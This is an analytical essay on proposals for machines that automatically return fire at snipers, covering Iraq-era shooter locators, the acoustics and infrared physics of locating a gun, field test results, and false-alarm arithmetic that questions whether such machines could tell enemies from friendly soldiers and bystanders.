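# Automatic counter-fire against snipers, and the distinction between returning fire and firing first

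## The proposal to let machines return fire, and where it came from

Automatic counter-fire is a proposal to use armed machines against gunmen. Sensors detect a shot, a computer locates the gun, and a powered weapon fires back at that location, with no human decision between the first shot and the reply. Removing the person is the only new part, and supporters justify it by arguing that a person is too slow and that shooting back seems to need less human control than shooting first.

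During the American war in Iraq, which began in March 2003, soldiers often could not tell that somebody was shooting at them. The proposal to let machines return fire grew out of this problem.

### Snipers in Iraq

In the U.S. Air Force's *Technology helps locate shooters* (2003), Juan Carbonell, who helped develop a network of gunfire sensors for the American military, said troops in Iraq had reported that their vehicles were sometimes so noisy that two or three shots arrived before anyone noticed. The problem was worst in convoys, where up to 100 vehicles rumbled through the dust and the people inside could not tell whether a bullet had just flown past, according to New Atlas' *Vehicle-mounted Acoustic Sniper Detection System* (2005).

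Troops on foot could at least hear the shot, but they could not always find the man who fired it. Chivers (2006), in *`They hit us, and then they are gone,' one Marine says*, followed a Marine patrol in the town of Karma after a single bullet went through a lance corporal. At the debriefing, the sergeants told everyone to cross open ground quickly and camouflage the radios. They said little about killing the sniper, because nobody knew where he was. At an outpost in Ramadi, where snipers hit four of the 40 soldiers within a few months, a sergeant told the Arizona Daily Star that the search was "like trying to find a fly in a forest".

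John Plaster, a retired Army sniper instructor who commented on an insurgent video of nearly a dozen attacks for ABC News' *Baghdad Sniper* (2006), saw a gunman who chose his escape route in advance and left at once. By the time American quick-reaction forces reached such scenes, according to American Rifleman's *Winning the Sniper War in Iraq*, the snipers had usually dumped their rifles and blended into the neighbourhood. Once a man in ordinary clothes has put down his gun, he has escaped even if he is still in plain view, because nobody can pick him out.

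It is harder to say how big the problem was. In October 2007 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.4 billion for equipment against snipers. In the Department of Defense's *FY 2008 Global War on Terror Amendment* (2007), officials put the fatality rate among sniper victims at over 70 percent, and at first they also claimed, wrongly, that attacks had quadrupled in a year. Reporters at USA Today checked the claim against data from coalition headquarters and found 386 sniper attacks in 2006 and 269 in 2007 up to 26 October, about 15 percent fewer per day (UPI, 2007). The Pentagon withdrew the claim but kept the request, arguing that insurgents might yet shift to sniping and cause more casualties with it than with roadside bombs.

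Elkus (2007), in *The Guns of Baghdad*, was sceptical of the scare. He cited official statistics in which snipers had killed 48 coalition soldiers since the start of the war, though he warned that reliable figures were hard to find. If snipers killed seven in ten of the people they hit, 48 deaths would mean they hit fewer than 70 people in four and a half years, yet 655 attacks were recorded in the latest 22 months alone. Either most attacks hit nobody or different offices were counting different things, and quite possibly both.

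### From a warning to a laser

The first remedy was a better warning. BBN Technologies developed a shooter locator called Boomerang for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. A shooter locator is a sensor system that computes the direction, and often the distance, of a gun that has fired. Boomerang's microphones, on a pole at the back of a Humvee, pick up the crack a supersonic bullet makes along its path (the shock wave) and the bang at the gun's barrel (the muzzle blast). A speaker inside the vehicle then gives a warning such as "Incoming, 5 o'clock".

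The project was hurried through development in two months, according to CBS News' *High-Tech Tools For War In Iraq*, and Marine and Army units volunteered to take the first 50 into battle. A sniper detector cost about $10,000 at the time. Karen Wood, who supervised the work, asked, "Is a 20 percent solution better than nothing?" She answered that it was, if it saved lives.

Wood had in mind an inexperienced man with an AK-47 who often missed with his first shot, which gave soldiers time to shoot back or get out of the way. A quick warning is valuable against him because his next shot might kill someone. Plaster, by contrast, was describing a marksman who hits his target and leaves. The harm is already done by the time a sensor can detect anything, so a faster reply can at most stop him from trying again another day.

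Engineers at the Naval Research Laboratory were working on using aircraft to detect gunfire when Marines told them that a ground system was more urgent, because troops kept coming under sniper fire and could not locate its source. Pauli, Seisler and colleagues presented the resulting system in *Infrared Detection and Geolocation of Gunfire and Ordnance Events* at a symposium in London in October 2004. An infrared camera on a vehicle's mast detected the flash of the gun. A separate mount, which carried more cameras, a laser rangefinder and laser illuminators, then turned to the spot within two seconds. The illuminators were meant to mark the shooter's position so that Marines on foot could aim at it. The engineers noted that the illuminators could also "serve as a surrogate for return-fire".

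iRobot put a similar set of sensors on its PackBot, a small tracked robot, and called the combination REDOWL. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007) had the headline "Robots Allowed to Point, But Not Shoot".

### Singer's passage and the counterpunch

P. W. Singer, a defence analyst, connected pointing at a sniper with shooting back. In *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009), published on 28 January 2009 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, he presented some of what he had learned while researching his book *Wired for War*. He had spent several years talking to roboticists, soldiers and officials. The article listed several pressures to give military robots more autonomy, including that one operator has to supervise many machines, and that a robot that needs permission to fire is useless if an enemy cuts the radio link. It then presented the argument for counter-fire, beginning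 with response time.

Singer wrote that a human operator cannot react quickly enough in some kinds of combat. He gave the example of C-RAM, which by his account was already shooting down rockets and mortar rounds in Iraq and Afghanistan without human command. He also described robots with "counter-sniper" equipment, which could automatically track down anyone who fired and put a laser beam on him. A person still had to decide whether to shoot, and the enemy might get away in those seconds, so Singer raised the option of letting the machine shoot. An American officer, whom Singer did not name, saw no technical obstacle to this, saying that if a machine can automatically hit something with a laser range finder, "you can hit it with a bullet."

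Singer quoted Noah Shachtman, who edited Wired magazine's military reporting, on whether people would accept such a machine. "People tend to feel a little bit differently about the counterpunch than the punch," Shachtman said. A counterpunch here is force used in reply to an attack, rather than force that opens one. Singer then cited a claim about deterrence from Gordon Johnson of Joint Forces Command, and added his own worry that each exception to human control leads to the next.

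The officer was talking about what engineers could build, while Shachtman was describing how people feel, without citing a survey or saying that the feeling was justified. He was not promoting the idea, either. Earlier in the article, he compared the military's constant assurances that a man would stay in the loop to brainwashing. The passage therefore gives a fair picture of why the idea appealed to people, but little evidence that it would work or be right.

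The officer's remark also leaves out a step. The Navy system's mount swung toward the shot automatically, but the operator then fine-tuned the aim before using the rangefinder or the illuminators. At least one machine of this kind therefore still needed a person to act between detecting a shot and using a laser, let alone returning fire. The operator can also move a laser that lands on the wrong window.

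The one piece of research on speed that Singer cited has a similar gap. The Army had found in 2004 that armed ground robots with a "quickdraw" response were much more effective than an unarmed version that had to call for fire from elsewhere. The case for automatic counter-fire instead needs a comparison between an armed robot that fires automatically and one that waits for a person's approval.

Two weeks later, in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, Singer (2009) gave a different reason to like a machine that shoots second. He described soldiers bursting into a room with milliseconds to tell enemies from civilians. A robot could go in instead and "only shoot at someone who shoots first", because no soldier dies if the robot is shot. But if the robot is the only thing in the line of fire, and can survive being shot at or is cheap enough to lose, its operator can take a few seconds to look.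 The robot's ability to wait therefore does not obviously help the case for removing the human from the decision. Singer wanted to restrict robots to non-lethal weapons when they acted autonomously, and to let only a human authorise lethal ones.

### Who decides, and how much the machine does

People use "in the loop" for several different arrangements. It usually means human approval, where the machine fires only after a person agrees. Under human veto, commonly called "on the loop", the machine fires unless a person stops it. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

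Automatic counter-fire is a narrow case of that last definition, since a person becomes a target only because the computer has located a gunshot at his position. Adding a veto changes less than one might hope, because the weapon still fires if the person watching does nothing or is still working out what the noise was.

Singer's account of Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, has examples of both arrangements. In Semi-Automatic mode, people work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot. In Automatic mode, the system works without its operators, who receive the data and can override it. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes had Aegis in Semi-Automatic mode when the system displayed an Iranian airliner as an assumed enemy fighter. The hard data indicated otherwise, but none of the 18 sailors and officers in the command crew challenged the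 display. They authorised the system to fire, and 290 people died. The crew formally had to approve the shot, but Singer argued that in practice they had only a veto, which they did not use.

Counter-sniper systems can have four degrees of automation: reporting the direction of a shot, aiming a camera, aiming a gun, and firing.

Military use of machines that report a shooter's direction is well documented. The U.S. Army's *Shooter-detection 'Boomerangs' helping in Iraq* (2009) describes how Boomerang alerted soldiers at a base in Basra to a shooter's location so that they could return fire themselves. RTX, the manufacturer, claims to have fielded more than 12,000 Boomerang systems.

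In the evidence from these years, the machines that aim a camera are prototypes. The Navy engineers were building five and planned to give four of them to the 1st Marine Expeditionary Force in 2004 for Marines to try out and criticise, which is still some way short of routine service.

Aiming a gun looks like a small mechanical change, since a powered mount that can turn a camera towards a shot can turn a weapon the same way. In 2004 Pauli and colleagues raised the idea only as a question for the trials, which was whether an operator who had looked at the picture would have enough confirmation to permit counter-fire "via manually controlled or gimbal-slewed weaponry" (a gimbal is a pivoting mount, and slewing means turning it towards a given direction). The operator would check, among other things, whether the shot had come from a hostile gunman or from a friendly soldier whose gun had gone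 off by accident.

Firing without a human operator was only a proposal. The armed ground robot that Singer described, SWORDS, could carry a rifle or a machine gun, but a soldier operated it by remote control. By 2007, Singer reported, the Army had solicited proposals for a system capable of "autonomous engagement without human intervention". An advisory group in the Office of the Secretary of Defense had suggested in 2006 that armed autonomous systems might have permission to destroy weapons but not suspected combatants. That would let a machine shoot at a tank but would be of little use against a man holding a rifle. C-RAM is at most an indirect precedent, because it destroys the shell in the air and does not fire at the person who launched it.

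Counter-fire is automatic only if the machine fires without human approval. A gun that aims at the source of a shot but waits for someone to press a button still needs that approval, however fast it aims. To justify removing human approval, one has to defend three claims.

The machine must correctly locate where the shot came from, and whoever is there when its bullet arrives must be both the person who fired and an enemy. The time saved by skipping human approval must also matter. A machine can find the shooter and aim at him while still needing a person's approval to fire, so the decision alone must take long enough for him to escape. Finally, Shachtman's remark about the counterpunch needs a firmer basis than a feeling. Something must make it acceptable for a machine to return fire without a person's approval but unacceptable for it to fire first.

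## Locating a shooter from one shot

Before a machine can return fire, it has to locate the gun, and a careful sniper may fire only once. Most shooter locators use microphones. The time between the bullet's shock wave (the crack) and the muzzle blast (the bang) depends on how far away the gun is.

### A crack and a bang

The muzzle blast spreads in all directions at the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. A rifle bullet travels faster, so anyone it passes hears the crack of its shock wave before the muzzle blast.

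The shock wave is a cone with the bullet at its tip. A faster bullet makes a narrower cone:

sin(cone angle) = c / v

Here c is the speed of sound, v is the speed of the bullet, and the cone angle is the angle between the bullet's path and the surface of the cone. For a bullet at 800 metres per second, c / v is 0.425 and the angle is about 25 degrees.

The direction of the crack is misleading because the shock wave moves at right angles to the surface of the cone, so it reaches a listener from a point along the bullet's path and not from the gun. In this example, a soldier who turned towards the crack after a near miss would be looking about 65 degrees away from the shooter. The muzzle blast does come from the gun, so a locator with one set of microphones also needs to pick up this quieter second sound.

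An array finds the direction of a sound by comparing when it reaches each microphone. Volgyesi, Balogh and colleagues (2007), in *Shooter Localization and Weapon Classification with Soldier-Wearable Networked Sensors*, described how they did this with four microphones on a soldier's helmet. The gun is so far away that the sound wave is practically flat when it arrives. For any two microphones, the extra distance the wave travels to reach the second one is therefore

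u · r = c (t₂ − t₁)

where r is the line from the first microphone to the second, u is an arrow of length one pointing the way the sound is travelling, and t₁ and t₂ are the arrival times. Three microphones narrow the answer to two possible directions, and a fourth picks between them. The software also discards any two arrival times that are further apart than sound would need to cross the gap between the microphones, because a single wave could not have produced both.

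The microphones on the helmets were about 20 centimetres apart. At that spacing, a one-degree shift in the source's direction changes the difference in arrival times by at most 10 microseconds, which is why the electronics could sample each microphone up to a million times a second.

### From a delay to a distance

Suppose that the bullet passes very close to the microphones. It takes range / v to get there, and the muzzle blast takes range / c. The delay between the two sounds is the difference between these times, so

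range = delay / (1/c − 1/v)

If a gun is 400 metres away and its bullet averages 800 metres per second, the bullet arrives after 0.50 seconds and the muzzle blast after 1.18 seconds. Putting the 0.68-second delay into the formula gives a distance of 400 metres.

Each extra metre of range adds about 1.7 milliseconds to the delay, so a timing error of five milliseconds changes the estimated range by only about three metres. Errors in direction matter more. At 400 metres, an error of 2 degrees moves the computed point about 14 metres to the side, which on a city street could easily place it in the house next door.

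One microphone is enough to measure the delay. The *Technical Report of the Video Event Reconstruction and Analysis (VERA) System* (2019) describes software that uses the sound from a single video to estimate how far the shooter was from the camera. The software needs a second video to estimate where the shooter was.

The formula also depends on the bullet's speed, which the person being shot at does not know. Snarski, Scheibner and colleagues (2006), in *Autonomous UAV-Based Mapping of Large-Scale Urban Firefights*, measured mean speeds of 714 metres per second for an AK-47 and 958 for an M16. A locator that assumed 800 for every rifle would place an AK-47 fired from 400 metres away at about 364 metres, and an M16 fired from the same distance at about 449, even if neither bullet slowed down on the way.

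Volgyesi and colleagues avoided this guess by measuring the directions of both sounds. Their solution for a single sensor can be rearranged as

range = c × delay / (1 − cos α)

where α is the angle between the direction of the crack and the direction of the bang. A slower bullet makes a wider cone, which brings the two directions closer together, so the angle does the work that the assumed speed did before. In the 400-metre example, α is about 65 degrees and the range again comes out at 400 metres. This formula also works when the bullet passes well wide of the microphones, a case the near-miss version ignores. The drawback is that errors in direction now affect the distance too: one degree of error in α moves the answer by about 11 metres.

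Both formulas treat the bullet's speed as constant. Air resistance slows the bullet, so the crack arrives later than it would at constant speed and the gap between the crack and the bang shrinks. Volgyesi and colleagues warned that this makes the computed range too short, but left the correction for future work.

Neither formula accounts for wind. A crosswind of 10 metres per second would carry the muzzle blast about 12 metres sideways during its 1.18-second trip, making the gun seem nearly 2 degrees off its true direction. A machine can correct for this if it has data on the wind between itself and the gun, but a sensor on its mast only measures the wind there.

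### Adding a camera

Microphones cannot detect a shot until its sound reaches them. In a press release published by DefenceTalk (2008), the manufacturer QinetiQ said that its Ears detector, which it had tested at bases in Afghanistan, announced a shot's direction and distance in less than a tenth of a second. The muzzle blast from a rifle 400 metres away takes more than a second to arrive, so at that range the figure can only be the computer's processing time after the microphones pick up the shot.

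The muzzle flash reaches a sensor at once. Pauli and colleagues reported that the Naval Research Laboratory's infrared camera located it to within one degree, or 7 metres to either side at 400 metres. In VIPER, an earlier programme in 1996, the laboratory fired more than 15,000 rounds from small arms and detected every type of weapon at or beyond its maximum effective range. These are the developers' own results, but VIPER used far more rounds than any of the acoustic tests described below.

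A single camera cannot measure the distance to a flash. The Navy system used a laser rangefinder for that, or measured the delay between the flash and the bang. Light takes practically no time to arrive, so the range is the speed of sound times the delay, and a delay of 1.18 seconds gives 400 metres. The calculation does not need the bullet's speed, and the bullet does not have to pass near the sensor. But the method only works if the bang arrives before the gunman fires again. Otherwise, the computer may match the sound of one shot with the flash of another.

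The flash, or at least its reflection, must also be visible to the camera. The Navy's test images included one flash reflected from the wall of a room and another that was partly hidden. If an obstacle hides the gun completely, microphones may still pick up the shot.

Size, cost and field of view are further obstacles. The Navy's camera needed cryogenic cooling, and its processor weighed 160 pounds and drew 800 watts. *Muzzle flash localization for the dismounted soldier* (Scott, 2015) describes a sensor meant for a soldier on foot. Each pixel covered 0.13 degrees, or about 90 centimetres at 400 metres, but the whole picture was only 29 degrees wide, which left about nine-tenths of the horizon out of view. SPIE's *Detecting muzzle flashes with multispectral imaging may increase soldier survivability* reports that other systems were generally limited by cost, by size and weight, or by field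 of view.

Weiland compared the two kinds of sensor in *Increasing ROWS Lethality with Optical Weapon Detection Systems*. He was chief engineer at Radiance Technologies, which makes the WeaponWatch infrared detector, so he had a commercial interest, but his comparison largely agrees with the physics.

| | Microphones | Infrared camera |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Within degrees | Within fractions of a degree |
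| Distance | Within a few percent | None without another sensor |
| Field of view | All directions | Wherever the camera points |
| Small-arms fire covered | Supersonic bullets passing within tens of metres | Any shot in view, over about half a square kilometre |
| Several shots at once | May delay processing | Yes |
| Picture of the scene | No | Yes |

According to Weiland, the optical sensor's precision lets soldiers know "what window not which building". That is a fair description, since at 400 metres an error of half a degree shifts the estimated position by 3.5 metres, compared with 14 metres for an error of 2 degrees. His table also lists an advantage of microphones that matters for counter-fire. They detect bullets passing close by, so a detection is some evidence that the gunman was shooting at the vehicle. The camera detects every shot in its field of view, regardless of who fired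 it or at whom.

A machine that combines the two gets an accurate direction from the camera and the distance from the sound. Several developers have built such systems. Fox News' *Army tests new acoustic threat detection system* describes one, called Serenity, which has six microphones and eight optical sensors and can hang from a blimp or sit on a radio tower.

### Results from the firing range

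DARPA wanted Boomerang to find the direction of a shot to within 15 degrees either way, within one second, for rifle fire from 50 to 150 metres away that missed by 1 to 30 metres. One hour on a clock face covers 30 degrees, so this is just accurate enough for a loudspeaker to announce "5 o'clock". At 150 metres, an error of 15 degrees misplaces the gunman by 40 metres. Soldiers can search for him with a rough direction, but a gun that fired at the computed point would probably miss him and might hit somebody else. BBN, the manufacturer, has claimed that later versions also report the range and elevation in under a second.

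The more ambitious REDOWL was mounted on a robot, and its sensors fitted into a box the size of a book. Lipchitz (2005), in *BU technology is the brain behind new military robot prototype*, listed a camera with 300x zoom, a wide-angle camera, infrared and thermal imagers, three lasers, and a rangefinder that reached three kilometres. The acoustic sensor came from Boston University's research on hearing. Its inventor, Socrates Deligeorges, modelled it on how people and animals locate sounds, so he could put the microphones closer together than in a conventional array.

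iRobot's *Combat-Proven Robot to be Equipped with Enhanced Laser, Optical & Acoustic Systems* (2005) announced the results of a field test for the Army at a rifle and trapshooting range. Shooters fired more than 150 rounds from 9 mm pistols, M-16s and AK-47s, from over 100 metres away. REDOWL located the source 94 percent of the time, which leaves about nine failures in 150 rounds. The developers did not say how close a location had to be to count as a success. At 100 metres, an answer that is 2 degrees off is still within 3.5 metres, so the figure says little about the longer distances at which a sniper might prefer to work. A shooting range also has few walls to send back echoes.

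The later history of REDOWL adds little to this because it includes no measured error in metres or degrees. In the university's final report to the Army, *Photonics Research and Technology Insertion*, Bifano (2015) recorded that Special Operations Command had asked for three systems to test in Afghanistan and that initial reports from a trial at Fort Benning were "very favorable". A helmet version located 12 test rounds at a demonstration.

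A better-documented test took place at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center in April 2006, when an independent team from NIST, the American standards institute, evaluated the locator built by Volgyesi and colleagues. The evaluators knew where the shooters were, but the operators did not. Over one day, the shooters fired 196 rounds from six types of weapon, at distances of 50, 100, 200 and 300 metres, past mock-up wooden buildings and walls that produced echoes. Ten sensor nodes stood in an area of about 30 by 30 metres. The system detected every shot and calculated the bullets' paths with a precision of about one degree.

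Nobody is allowed downrange during live fire, so the nodes in the test stood still at points that surveyors had measured exactly. This made the test easier than field use, where a soldier's node would have to find its position by GPS, which could be wrong by a few metres, and its orientation with a compass accurate to one degree. The system also combined measurements from ten nodes, which a lone robot with a small array could not do. In Vanderbilt University's *Sniper location system turns heads* (2009), Akos Ledeczi, one of the developers, said of a single helmet that "the precision is not very high" because the microphones are so close together. With two or more nodes, he claimed, the direction was accurate to better than one degree and the range typically to within a few metres at 300 metres.

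Snarski and colleagues set up a harder scene to test FightSight, a proposed system that would map whole firefights from a drone. Two companies developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre. At a military site for urban training, shooters fired two AK-47s, two M16s, a pistol, a mortar and a hobby rocket, totalling 77 rounds in about five seconds. The engineers hung tin plates that spun in the wind to confuse the camera, and added steel and concrete surfaces to produce echoes. The sensors were on a ground vehicle up to 400 metres away because the budget did not cover a drone.

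The infrared camera tracked the heat of bullets in flight, so it could trace a bullet back to a gun whose flash was out of sight. In a run at 200 metres it detected 91 percent of the rounds with no false alarms, although it had more trouble with the AK-47s, whose bullets were slower. The tracks gave a shooter's position accurately from side to side but poorly along the line of fire.

The acoustic array, 32 microphones on a board about 80 centimetres square, detected 98 percent of the rounds in the same run, with a 2 percent false-alarm rate. It was accurate to about one degree at 200 metres but only about three degrees at 400, a sideways error of 21 metres. By combining sound, infrared and a three-dimensional model of the terrain, the team could place shooters to within half a metre at 400 metres.

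Half a metre would be accurate enough to aim a gun, but the calculation was preliminary. The engineers lined up the sound with the infrared picture by hand, using a single shot that each small arm fired before the main burst, which a real enemy would not provide. They also estimated that a working FightSight would deliver a complete report of enemy activity in "less than 1 minute". That is fast for a commander with a map but too slow for a machine meant to save a few seconds, though a stripped-down version could presumably report one gunman sooner. *Results of field testing with the FightSight infrared-based projectile tracking* (Snarski, Menozzi and colleagues, 2010) later described trials in dust, rain and darkness, including live-fire convoy exercises. By then the system had a near-real-time display.

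Networks of sensors spread over a wide area avoid some of these problems because they can work from the muzzle blast alone. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) analyses live-fire tests in Pittsburgh and reports that 96 percent of shots could be placed within 15 metres when at least six sensors contributed. It was written by employees of ShotSpotter, which sells gunshot detection to police forces. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026) describes a system of several cheap microphone arrays, each of which estimates a direction, and software that corrects for arrays facing the wrong way. The system's average error was under 6.5 metres over 25,000 square metres and under 15 metres over larger areas.

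Average errors in work published in 2026 are still in metres, which is accurate enough for sending a patrol car to an address. An average doesn't show the worst cases, which would matter most to the shooter's neighbours. A patrol in a hostile city may have no sensor network at all. Sallai, Lédeczi and Völgyesi explained that the military had stuck to stand-alone detectors because networked prototypes needed either many fixed sensors or a constant record of which way each wearable sensor was facing.

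### Echoes, quiet guns and bursts

The most obvious problem is echoes from buildings. A muzzle blast that bounces off a wall arrives late and from the direction of the wall. If another building blocks the direct sound, the microphones may pick up only the echo. The Navy engineers saw echoes cause range errors at "Little Baghdad", a mock town in Yuma, Arizona. Echoes also alter the sound. Volgyesi and colleagues found that firing one gun from different places changed the recorded blast more than firing different guns from the same place.

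To deal with echoes, their software divides the area into boxes and counts how many of the measured times, directions and ranges fit a shooter in each box. It then splits the box with the most matches into smaller ones and repeats the count. An echo that reached one sensor is unlikely to agree with the other nine, so it has little effect on the result. Defense One's *Soldiers gain combat edge with smart helmets* (2009) quoted Ledeczi as saying that the system could handle urban echoes, "which is something others systems can't do yet". But the method depends on comparing independent measurements, and a single array provides few of them.

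A bullet that flies slower than sound makes no shock wave, and so no crack. The 9 mm pistol in the FightSight trial fired at about 300 metres per second, so a detector that relies on the shock wave would miss it. FightSight's acoustic array could still locate the pistol because it used only the muzzle blast. A suppressor on a rifle causes the opposite problem, because it quietens the blast but leaves the crack of a supersonic bullet. The crack may then be good evidence that somebody fired, but give no bearing to the gun. BBN does not claim that Boomerang can detect suppressed weapons.

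When several guns fire at once, or one fires on automatic, it is hard to tell which bang belongs to which crack. The AK-47s in the FightSight trial fired 15 rounds in about 1.5 seconds, or one every tenth of a second. At 400 metres, six more bullets would pass the microphones before the bang of the first shot arrived. If the computer matched a crack with the bang of the next shot, the delay would be a tenth of a second too long and the gunman would appear about 59 metres further away. Infrared cameras work better in these cases because each flash appears at its own place in the picture.

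At 80 kilometres per hour, the vehicle moves about 15 metres between the two sounds of the 400-metre shot, and the computer has to correct for that. Its motion also causes problems for cameras, because nearby objects move quickly across the picture. In 2004, Pauli and colleagues listed their system's false-alarm rate on the move as "not known" and said they had designed it for stationary use.

Engine noise is a separate problem for microphones. Engineers at Acoem, a French manufacturer of gunshot detectors, found that the noise of a military vehicle hardly hides the shock wave of a rifle bullet, but the muzzle blast is roughly ten times weaker. For *Denoising by neural network for muzzle blast detection* (Pujol, Bevillacqua and colleagues, 2025), they added the recorded noise of a moving vehicle to recordings of 800 shots in quiet surroundings, then trained a small neural network to recover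 the clean sound. The network had to be small to run on the processor already inside Acoem's detectors, because military certification of a new processor would have taken too long.

The engineers tested the network on ammunition of a calibre that was not in its training data. When the average noise was as strong as the peak of the muzzle blast, the detector found 25 percent of the blasts without the network and 62 percent with it, which still left more than a third of the shots without a bearing to the gun. When the noise was ten times stronger, the figures were 25 and 40 percent. In quieter conditions the detector did slightly worse with the network than without it, so the engineers suggested running it on both the original and the cleaned-up sound.

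Oddly, the detector without the network did no worse when the noise became ten times stronger. Pujol and colleagues counted a blast as found if the detector raised an alert at about the right moment, and they noted that noise produces many false pulses. Some of the 25 percent may be noise that happened to come at the right time. Such a coincidence would count as a success in the results, but on a real vehicle it could make the computer search for a gunman in the direction of the noise. The experiment also used recordings of one vehicle at one speed, with the noise added afterwards, so it does not show how often the detector would be right on a real drive under fire.

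## Telling a hostile shooter from everyone else

Even a perfect shooter locator can only report where and when a gun fired. Before a machine fires back, somebody has to establish that the shooter is an enemy and is still there, neither of which can be determined from the sound of the shot.

A shot may well be enough to identify a lone gunman in an empty street as hostile, but in a city plenty of other people have guns and reasons to fire them. Some people nonetheless treat the shot alone as proof. Hilliker (2010), in *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?*, a paper for the US Naval War College, repeated what an operator of the armed robot SWORDS had told Singer, that the robot "would like you to shoot at it" because that identifies you as a valid target.

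### Who might have fired

The shooter may be a soldier on the same side. The Navy engineers had considered accidental shots from friendly guns, but friendly soldiers also fire on purpose. Once a patrol starts shooting back, its own rifles may account for most of the gunfire around the machine.

In March 2011 the US Army was about to send the first of more than 13,000 wearable gunshot detectors to Afghanistan. The officer managing the product said that it sensed the supersonic sound waves "generated by enemy gunfire" (Osborn, *Army deploying 'Individual Gunshot Detector'*, 2011), but American rifles generate such waves too. Engadget's *US Army to deploy Individual Gunshot Detector, essentially a radar for bullets* (2011) warned that the device could not tell friendly from hostile fire, and so might not help much in a firefight.

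QinetiQ's *EARS Gunshot Localization Systems* claims that the company's own shoulder-worn detector does not respond to nearby friendly fire. The likely explanation, given in The Firearm Blog's *Lend me your EARS*, is that the detector ignores any shot from within 50 metres. That would screen out shots from a soldier's own squad, but not from a friendly squad 200 metres away.

In Iraq, the type of gun was not a reliable way to identify an insurgent. American soldiers mostly carried M16s and M4s and insurgents mostly carried AK-47s, but Iraqi policemen and many householders carried AK-47s too. A policeman might be shooting at a robber, or at the same sniper the patrol is looking for. A householder might even shoot at the patrol because he thinks burglars are at his gate. The machine could correctly detect that he had fired at it, but it would still be a mistake to treat him as an enemy.

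People in Baghdad also fired into the air to celebrate. Scientific American's *The Fog of War* raised this problem when DARPA was planning to send an experimental laser to Iraq to locate snipers from the way a bullet's shock wave moved dust in the air. Philip Coyle, a former director of testing at the Pentagon, said that before troops could shoot back they needed "a high-confidence system producing accurate results". He was talking about troops, who can still look before they fire.

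A locator that relies on the shock wave avoids some false alarms. An instructor told the U.S. Army that fireworks cannot set it off. Most celebratory shots would pass too far away to trigger it, and Boomerang can also recognise outgoing fire. But a bullet that a friendly soldier fires past the vehicle at an enemy produces the same crack as an enemy bullet that misses the vehicle.

### The struck-metal demonstration

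A sniper detector might also react to a sound that isn't a gunshot. On 3 October 2005, iRobot demonstrated REDOWL, its robot with sniper-detecting sensors, at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army in Washington. In the Boston Globe article *Robotic-vacuum maker, BU team up on antisniper device*, Bray (2005) reported that testers struck pieces of metal to simulate gunshots. The robot promptly turned its camera and rangefinder towards the sound, as it had in earlier tests at a gun range in Medfield, Massachusetts.

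The visiting generals showed "an enormous amount of interest", according to Lipchitz. The robot aimed successfully in the demonstration, but with a gun on the same mount and no need for human approval, it could have shot the testers.

The demonstration does not prove that REDOWL would have made this mistake in the field. The engineers may have adjusted it to accept the sound of metal because they could not fire a rifle at a convention. iRobot's vice president claimed that REDOWL could distinguish a 9 mm pistol from an AK-47 or an M-16, which suggests that the software analyzed the sounds in some detail.

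The company's announcement, reprinted in SpaceWar's *Advanced Sniper Detection System For iRobot PackBot Unveiled* (2005), gave the 94 percent success rate for locating real gunfire but no false-alarm rate. It therefore does not show whether the system can tell gunfire from other loud noises, because a machine that reacted to every loud noise could score just as well on that test.

### Why rare shots make for bad alarms

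How much a false-alarm rate matters depends on how many harmless sounds the machine picks up for each hostile shot. The numbers below are made up for illustration, except the 94 percent, which comes from REDOWL.

Suppose that a machine picks up 1,000 sounds resembling gunshots, and that 20 of them are hostile shots. It catches 94 percent of these, which gives 18.8 correct alarms on average. It also misreads 2 percent of the other 980 sounds, which gives 19.6 false ones. The share of alarms that come from hostile shots is therefore

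18.8 / (18.8 + 19.6) = 49 percent

Only about half of the roughly 38 alarms are for hostile shots. The machine rejects 98 percent of harmless sounds, but there are 49 times as many of them as there are hostile shots. If 500 of the 1,000 sounds were hostile, 98 percent of the same machine's alarms would be correct. Its alarms are therefore least reliable on a quiet street, where firing by mistake is also hardest to excuse.

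The example makes the locator look better than it is because it assumes that the locator will usually reject any sound except a hostile shot. Now suppose that 100 of the 980 other sounds are gunshots by soldiers, police and householders. A good locator will correctly identify 94 of those as gunshots. Adding the hostile shots it detects and the 2 percent of noises it misreads gives about 130 alarms, of which only 14 percent come from an enemy.

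Manufacturers claim better figures. RTX's *Boomerang Gunshot Detection* advertises more than 95 percent detection and no false alerts from noises other than bullets. Soldier Systems reports that BBN claimed less than one percent false alarms for the wearable version. That is excellent if it means one alarm in 100 is false. But if it means the device misreads one harmless sound in 100, about a third of the alarms in the first example would still be false.

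A rate per hour is easier to interpret. Defense Industry Daily's *Sniping at US Forces Beginning to Boomerang* lists fewer than one false detection per 1,000 hours at vehicle speeds under 50 miles per hour. That would be very good for a loudspeaker in a single Humvee. But 100 vehicles each driving ten hours a day total 1,000 hours, so they could produce up to one false alarm a day. In 2006, snipers attacked coalition troops across Iraq about once a day. Other kinds of ambush would add genuine alarms, but an army that put automatic guns on hundreds of vehicles would still have to expect some of them to fire at empty space or at innocent people.

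### What soldiers reported

Independent figures from the field are scarce. In October 2005, StrategyPage reported that more than 100 gunshot detectors were in Iraq and that troops were "not wildly enthusiastic about them", mainly because of false alarms. By January 2007, according to StrategyPage, there were several hundred, and they had become more useful as manufacturers reduced the false alarms and improved the displays. Both reports are unsigned and give no rates, so they are better evidence of the trend than of how common false alarms were.

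The Army also tested wearable detectors on soldiers in the field. *Shot Detection for the Individual* (2009) reports that the Army sent 12 to the war zone in 2007, changed the design after user feedback, and sent 1,100 improved ones in 2008. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2011) called the device, which cost about $2,000, very popular with troops. An industry source who was selling the American military's version of Boomerang told Army Technology that it had tested worse than expected before his company improved it, and that it was now "relatively immune to false alarms". Donzier still considered false alarms a problem that needed work, and recommended additional sensors.

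Soldiers can like a detector that is sometimes wrong because after a false alarm they just duck, look round and carry on. We can't tell from their approval whether they would want the same device to fire a gun.

### Audits of city gunshot detectors

Police forces have much better records. When a ShotSpotter network in an American city detects a possible gunshot, officers go to the location and write down what they find.

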